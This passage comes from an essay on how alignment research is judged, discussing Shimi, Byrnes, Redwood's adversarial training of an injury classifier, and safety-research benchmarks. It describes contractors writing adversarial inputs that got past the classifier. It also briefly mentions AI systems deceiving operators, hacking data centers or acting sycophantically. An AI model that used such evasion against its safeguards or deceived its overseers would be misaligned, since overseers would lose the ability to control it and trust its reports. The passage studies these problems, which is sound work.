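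A commenter on Wentworth's post described an agent that shows why the difference matters. The agent keeps a tentative plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world. It scores each model against the evidence and adjusts the plan to work better under that model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better. The commenter argued that this agent should end up with the same plan as one that works out a best model first. But it never stores a best model, so an engineer who inspected it would not find its beliefs about the world in one place.

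Shimi's warning about criteria applies here too. The goals in the proof are close to quiz questions about P, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that answers them well knows P. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, openly calls the goals bets and points out that no theorem of this sort can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

Several researchers have since worked on the hypotheses. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, some long enough goal will make such an agent fail more often than that. The 2025 theorem needs the bound only up to a fixed n, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that few real agents will meet the hypothesis for large n. None of the agents that Richens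 and colleagues trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions met it, because each failed some goals completely. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank with n at about the rate in the formula.

Nayebi then proved a version that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, likewise allows random choices and hidden states, provided that δ is below one half, and needs far fewer goals. These results address Wentworth's complaint about hidden states but not his complaint about behavior. Nayebi proves that if two histories look the same now but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that seldom bets wrongly must remember which one it went through. He also derives "informational modularity"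 for tasks that come in separate blocks, but this only means that the agent's memory keeps the distinctions each block requires, which a single tangled memory could do as well as several separate ones.

This work partly fills in the step Shimi left open. "The agent has a world model" now has a definite meaning, and anyone can check it by asking the agent to choose between goals, without looking inside it. But the procedure starts from an agreed list of states and actions. The toy environment came with 20 states, but nobody has such a list for an AI agent working in a company's computer network. Lu and colleagues offer certificates for one transition at a time, which suits agents that are good at some things and bad at others. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether it lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. It can therefore confirm that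 an agent knows something people already know, but it helps little when the agent knows more than they do.

### Steve Byrnes and the inevitable tradeoffs

Most alignment arguments have no theorem in them. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected to people who dismissed an alignment proposal because it involved a safety–capabilities tradeoff, a choice in which making an AI system safer makes it less capable. He pictured the tradeoff as a dial and argued that every proposal has such dials. He gave four examples:

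- Testing a system before release makes it safer, but uses time, money and staff that could have gone into the next system.
- A system that waits for people to study it and understand its plans is slower than one that just acts.
- Internet access, money and extra computers make a system more capable, and make a failure harder to contain.
- A system that keeps closely to laws and customs will pass up some actions that would have worked very well.

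Byrnes disliked the dials because he expected some ambitious, competitive or desperate people to turn them towards capability. But if the dials are unavoidable, it makes sense to ask how much each one requires people to sacrifice for safety. He called this sacrifice the "alignment tax", a term he traced to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. The tax is 0% if safety requires no sacrifice, and infinite if people know how to build unsafe systems but not safe ones. Byrnes would reject a proposal only if the tax were infinite and the safe system were also too weak to help with alignment research, and would otherwise prefer a lower tax.

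Shimi's first reaction was that a list of examples is a particularly bad way to show that something is unavoidable, since the writer can pick them. He then noticed that Byrnes had listed places where a tradeoff could turn up in any proposal, rather than listing proposals. Byrnes lacked an argument that a tradeoff always turns up in at least one of those places.

Shimi modeled that argument on how computer scientists prove impossibility. Nancy Lynch, who surveyed a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing, recommended alternating between trying to build an algorithm and trying to prove that none can exist. When an attempt fails, the researcher asks whether the same reason would defeat every algorithm. Shimi asked what a proposal without any tradeoff would look like. Everyone would have to agree on what to do, he reasoned, so the people most worried about safety would have no further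 checks to ask for. He saw two ways this could happen. Further checks might be useless because the system hides its faults too well, but then those people would say not to build or release it, which is itself a tradeoff. Or they might be completely certain that the system is safe, which he thought extremely unlikely.

Shimi left out a third possibility, that more checking adds too little to be worth the time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a team puts the chance of serious harm at 2%, and another month of tests would bring it down to 1.99%. The team might well agree to stop. This fits neither of Shimi's two classes, because the team isn't certain of safety and testing wasn't useless, since earlier rounds caught most of the faults. It is an ordinary reason to stop testing, though it is more likely to apply to harms less serious than human extinction, since many people would spend a month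 to lower the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The case is a stronger objection to Shimi's reconstruction than to Byrnes's claim. Shimi treated "there is no tradeoff" and "nobody disagrees" as the same thing, but people can agree on where to set a tradeoff dial that still exists. Byrnes can reply that the team's dial has reached a point where turning it further gains almost nothing. That reply makes inevitability a much weaker claim, because an unavoidable dial might require giving up almost nothing. Shimi's answer about hidden faults has a related weakness, because refusing to build a system is a tradeoff for a developer but isn't a dial on the alignment proposal that Byrnes was defending.

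Holtman, who had argued with Shimi about formal methods, disputed Byrnes's claim that a lower tax is always better. He argued that governments need safety measures they can force selfish developers to use, so whether an outsider can tell how a developer has set the dial matters more than the size of the tax. Byrnes added this point to his post but kept his view of the tax. He replied that more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, however good the enforcement, and that nobody can watch several billion graphics chips scattered around the world.

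### Redwood's adversarial training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to learn about much stronger models by experimenting on current ones. Shimi pieced together its strategy in conversations with Buck Shlegeris, who worked there. Shlegeris started from a technique for aligning AI systems and asked which parts of it were beyond current technology. Shimi had expected Redwood to start instead from a danger, such as deception, and build a small version of it.

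The technique was adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that make a model behave badly, an overseer judges the responses, and developers train the model on the failures. For very capable models, the adversary would have to be an AI system too, but Redwood used people as both adversary and overseer. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the task, which was to continue a story without anyone getting hurt. One model wrote continuations and a second, the classifier, filtered out those with injuries. Redwood did not yet have a single model that avoided injuries by itself, so it used simple search instead, generating continuations until the classifier accepted one.

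Researchers have used other stand-ins to study debate, an alignment technique in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. They have had people play all the parts, and have also had image models argue over a picture while a judge model saw only the pixels they selected.

According to Shimi, researchers learn from such experiments whether they succeed or fail. If researchers fail even with people filling in for the missing technology, they have found a difficulty that better technology may not remove. In the debates between people, for example, dishonest debaters found a tactic that honest ones struggled to answer, and the researchers rewrote the rules. If researchers succeed, they have practiced a part of the technique that someone will eventually need to do quickly and well.

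Shimi usually ended an analysis with ways to break each step, but here he could hardly find any. If a simplified problem turned out too hard or too easy, he wrote, the researchers would learn from that and adjust the next one. He attributed this to the strategy being meant to build skill rather than support an argument. But a commenter suggested that a team without a lot of good judgment could keep trying variations on the same not-quite-right idea.

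Shimi's explanation is reasonable for building skill, since practice isn't a claim that can be refuted. But Redwood also wanted to find out whether adversarial training could make a model extremely reliable. Being hard to break was a defect for that purpose, because a strategy under which every result counts as progress can't settle the question.

The outcome illustrates the defect. In September 2022 Redwood Research published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood had hoped for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injurious continuation, and it fell well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly sampled text. Using Redwood's attack tools, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.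 Redwood said the project had produced much less alignment progress than hoped and that its original announcement had been too positive.

Redwood didn't claim a negative result either, because its own choices could explain the failure. The models were too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. The team had told its contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few gruesome ones. Redwood also updated the model only once while contractors were using the final tools. It suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style.

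Shimi's last step was to extract the knowledge. He had allowed for an unsolved problem, which reveals a hard part of the technique, and a solved one, which gives practice. But Redwood's problem stayed unsolved for reasons that may have had little to do with the technique. Shimi wrote before the retrospective and had used the classifier as his example of a part that Redwood had successfully built.

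The choice of task was also a problem. A classifier can let an injury through because it doesn't understand the story, even if it is "trying its best", as Redwood put it. A bigger model would have scored better, but no one would have learned much about alignment from it. The catastrophes Redwood feared, such as an AI hacking its own data center and feeding the operators false data, require skill. A system can avoid those just by not doing them. So Redwood kept the form of the technique but changed the kind of failure it was supposed to prevent. Shimi could have listed this as a way to break the replacement step.

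Critics later said that more reading beforehand might have warned the team that it had picked an unusually hard version of the problem, in which the adversary could write anything, though they granted that too much reading can make researchers give up on ideas early. Redwood corrected course much as Shimi had predicted, moving to simple tasks that a computer could check, which gave it results far faster than working with contractors. But faster rounds only help answer the original question if the team decides before each one which results would count against adversarial training and which would only count against how the team carried it out.

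## Does this help anyone judge conceptual work?

Redwood's result was hard to interpret even though Redwood had a model to test. Reviewers of a conceptual proposal usually have less evidence, because the system it concerns doesn't exist. They can only judge the reasoning, and it is easy to judge it by how it looks. Some reject a proposal because its method is unfamiliar, and others accept one because it contains an experiment or a theorem.

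Shimi's remedy is to write out the steps. Critics can then focus on the step that the argument most depends on, and newcomers can see what a piece of work is for. He also wanted a library of strategies that researchers could reuse, such as the smoothed analysis he recognized in the argument about convergent subgoals.

A funder can't rank research programs from lists of their steps, though. World-model theorems are weakest at the step where someone applies them to a real system, while Redwood's project was weakest where the team studied one kind of failure in place of another. The lists don't show which weakness is worse.

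An argument can also be well organized and wrong. Suppose two reviewers agree that an argument has five steps and needs all of them. If one gives each step a 90% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, and the other gives each step 80%, the first should give the whole argument a 59% chance and the second 33%.

### Standards that depend on the field

Shimi doesn't expect a general rule of science to settle such disagreements. In 2022 he complained that the famous philosophers of science had looked for a few simple rules to apply everywhere. As he reads them, Karl Popper wanted scientists to drop a theory once observations contradicted it, which would have been a mistake with Copernicus's and Galileo's theory that the Earth moves. Paul Feyerabend saw that no such rule fits the whole history of science and concluded that "anything goes", so he missed regularities that do exist. Thomas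 Kuhn allowed each science only one paradigm at a time. That last reading is a little unfair to Kuhn, who also described an early stage in which rival schools compete, and alignment may well be at that stage.

Shimi thinks a strategy can work in one field and fail in another, so researchers need to know what conditions it depends on. His example, taken from the physicist Anthony Zee, is that physicists who have to guess an unknown function often assume it is a dull one, and they are usually right. For instance, the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its starting angle, but going from a tiny angle to 30 degrees lengthens it by less than 2%. Nobody should expect the function learned by a large neural network to be that dull. Shimi concludes that physicists owe some of their success to having easier problems.

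If no single standard fits every field, it may be wise to keep several lines of research going. In *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, also from 2022, Shimi distinguishes four levels at which researchers can do this:

- One researcher or tradition can combine many methods. Archaeologists reconstructed a fifth-century sacrifice in the Maya city of Tikal from burned remains, isotopes, buildings, images, missionaries' reports and oral stories.
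- Several groups can take different approaches to the same precise question.
- They can make the question precise in different ways, which Shimi calls operationalizing it.
- They can work on different problems.

Shimi expects variety to help most in approaches and operationalizations, and he takes his main examples from Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of chemistry. When chemists around 1800 passed an electric current through water, hydrogen appeared at one electrode and oxygen at the other, sometimes inches away. If the current was splitting water molecules, the gases should have come out in the same place. One chemist decided that water was an element, and that each kind of electricity combined with it to make a different gas. Others thought the current carried one of the gases invisibly across, or that chains of molecules passed their parts along. Chang argues that chemists were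 right not to settle on one explanation, because Svante Arrhenius later built his theory of ions from parts of three rival systems.

Chemists also disagreed about how to define atoms. They could measure that water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but that fits both HO, if an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H₂O, if it weighs 16 times as much. For decades they worked with rival systems based on weights, gas volumes, electrolysis and how one element replaces another in a compound. By the 1860s they had agreed on roughly the modern formulas.

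Shimi is much warier of variety in the problems themselves, because researchers with many problems to choose from tend to pick the easy ones. That is fine for general progress but dangerous if one particular problem has to be solved.

These cases are good evidence that variety can help, but chemists could run electrolysis on a bench, and new results kept favoring some ideas over others. A field without such results might just accumulate approaches. In Shimi's own counterexample, linguists can't observe the lost parent languages of language families, but he grants that they have reconstructed them very successfully with one operationalization. The archaeologists at Tikal had no direct access either, but they needed many methods. So knowing that a field lacks direct access isn't enough to decide how much variety it needs. Shimi thinks the answer depends on whether the evidence is scattered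 or concentrated in a few rich places, but he admits that he hadn't yet turned this into a test for alignment.

### Refine

Shimi acted on the idea anyway by running Refine, an incubator at Conjecture for people who might develop radically new conceptual approaches to alignment, from August to October 2022. He looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual for the field, and chose five. They were to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment research produces knowledge, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. He mentored them himself because he thought an established researcher would pull newcomers towards an existing research program.

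In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the pilot 0 out of 5 by its own standard. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established work. Of the other three, one was still developing an idea, one had moved to building up the field, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

He was happier with the rest. The participants wrote roughly 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the program. The Alignment Forum's *Refine* page includes a post on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem and another on tying AI systems' internal representations to human ones. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some participants had worked on alignment before. He also got negative feedback.

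Shimi first blamed his recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also regretted spending the time mostly on discussions of epistemological vigilance and unbounded atomic optimization, and on giving feedback on ideas. He now thought the group should have started with exercises, a brief overview of existing research and a lot of practice at finding flaws in models of alignment.

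He decided against another cohort partly because SERI MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers under mentors, was already bringing people into conceptual work. He had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers in the hope that they would work out what to do. That seemed to him to leave the hard question to them, when his own team was supposed to be answering it.

Refine is weak evidence for or against Shimi's method. It had five participants and no comparison group, and he counted new research agendas, which doesn't measure how well anyone judges an argument. His regrets are more informative. After three months of teaching these ideas, he wished he had spent more of that time on criticizing actual proposals.

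### Methodological therapy

Shimi and his two teammates at Conjecture, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux, interviewed alignment researchers, including Wentworth and Byrnes, about what took up their time. The most common answers were running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems.

In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) responded that researchers can sometimes do without each of these. Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, and Faraday worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them. Complexity theorists have gathered evidence that P does not equal NP without proving it. Shimi thought researchers often follow a "cached methodology", a habitual view of how research should go that they no longer recognize as a choice. For example, someone might assume that proof is the only way to learn whether a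 statement is true.

The "therapy" was to ask researchers what they wanted to learn and which habits they were following, then show them how past scientists had achieved similar aims by other means. The team also planned to ask what the old habit was good for, since replacing it carelessly could slow the researcher down.

A commenter with a doctorate in physics pointed out that each of Shimi's examples involved at least one of the four activities. Physicists also divide the labor, so a theorist who runs no experiments may depend on someone else's. Shimi answered that he only meant no single activity is always necessary. The commenter agreed but thought this went without saying. Whether it does depends on how many researchers believe otherwise. We can't tell that from a list of what they find time-consuming, since people may spend months on a proof because they need one.

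Shimi admitted that the team had so far failed to explain, even to itself, how better models of knowledge production would quickly improve alignment research. He planned to try the therapy on Conjecture's interpretability team and the Refine participants before offering it more widely.

### Should newcomers aim for originality?

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Roman Leventov proposed that the program add seminars on the philosophy of science and on research strategy, citing Shimi's account of the field's difficulties as one reason. He argued that students usually learn these subjects from their supervisors over several years, and that a program lasting a few months is too short for that.

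Leventov disagreed with Shimi's claim that the field needed far more conceptual approaches. He thought that, with limited people and time, the best number was probably five to seven or even fewer. He expected three or four sound approaches, combined, to cover nearly all the complexity of human values, so he thought most people should help existing approaches mature. He wanted much more originality in neighboring areas, such as information security and the governance of advanced AI.

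A MATS organizer replied that the program did not endorse "maximizing originality". The program taught broad knowledge, depth in one area and originality together, and had already run workshops on research strategy. The organizer disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, because the organizer saw some chance that alignment would need radically new approaches.

The number of approaches matters less than whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of working, and one success is enough. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 83%. Now suppose all five depend on a shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 60% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to about 49%. Adding ten more approaches that depend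 on the same assumption can't raise it above 50%.

Shimi's lists of steps could help here. A newcomer's idea may look original but still depend on the same assumption as everyone else's, and writing out the steps is a reasonable way to check this. SERI MATS could then ask for something more specific than originality.

### How well can anyone judge safety research?

Researchers have since measured research judgment directly, mainly because they hope AI systems will take over some of the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals from questions that might have motivated real projects. The proposals were plans for experiments, so the benchmark covers applied alignment research rather than conceptual work.

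Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Each had 90 minutes to score five sets of three, about six minutes per proposal, and then spent an hour discussing them with a partner. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The first scores support that doubt, because when one researcher preferred a proposal, others agreed only 53% of the time.

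Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% across all judgments made afterwards, and it reached 68% only when the person judging had also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. This figure applies only to clear cases, and the labels record what researchers preferred, not how the projects would have turned out.

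The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels on 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this is barely above chance, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 matched only 48% at a low reasoning setting and 60% at the highest, which suggests that longer reasoning helped it.

Some of the models' mistakes were superficial. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models given examples of earlier judgments often relied on rules of thumb, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Shimi had made a similar complaint about people who judged work by its type of method.

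In the human judges' recorded discussions, misreading accounted for 17% of disagreements and confusing text for another 6%. His method of listing the steps clearly might prevent many of those. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Writing out the steps would help them locate that disagreement but not resolve it. It would do little about the 21% of cases in which they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

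In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark closer to conceptual work, which tests judgments of single arguments. The dataset contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions on decision theory, philosophy, AI risk and other topics. The researchers chose arguments because, as Epoch AI puts it, people can still judge an argument's quality when they disagree about the final answer.

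According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses part of the dataset, the ratings include an argument's strength and its centrality, and the scoring multiplies the two. A devastating objection to a side issue might get 0.9 for strength and 0.1 for centrality, which multiply to 0.09. A fair objection to the main point might get 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.40. This scoring closely matches Shimi's advice to focus on the step the argument depends on.

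People who rated the same argument agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. The agreement suggests that judging one argument carefully may be more reliable than judging a whole proposal in six minutes. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything in the dataset, so a model that scores well may mostly have learned Cooper's standards.

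The index combines this dataset with two others. One tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns "A and B" a higher probability than "A", though consistent beliefs can still be wrong. The other contains decision theory questions with definite answers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Models were further from the ceiling in rating arguments and in staying consistent.

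AI systems have done better where researchers can measure results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods reduced them significantly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that these benchmarks are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training. *TasteVal* (2026) gives researchers a fixed problem and scores how efficiently they experiment on it. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computation that the best human experts did.

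These results support Shimi's premise that judging research is much harder without a result to check, but neither *TASTE* nor the study of automated researchers tests his method. Someone could test it by giving half the judges a proposal and the other half the same proposal with its steps written out. With about 350 independent judgments per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 60% to 70%. But agreement could also rise because everyone who reads the same list will miss whatever it leaves out. It would be better to use old projects with known outcomes, such as Redwood's, and ask judges who had never heard of them to predict what went wrong.
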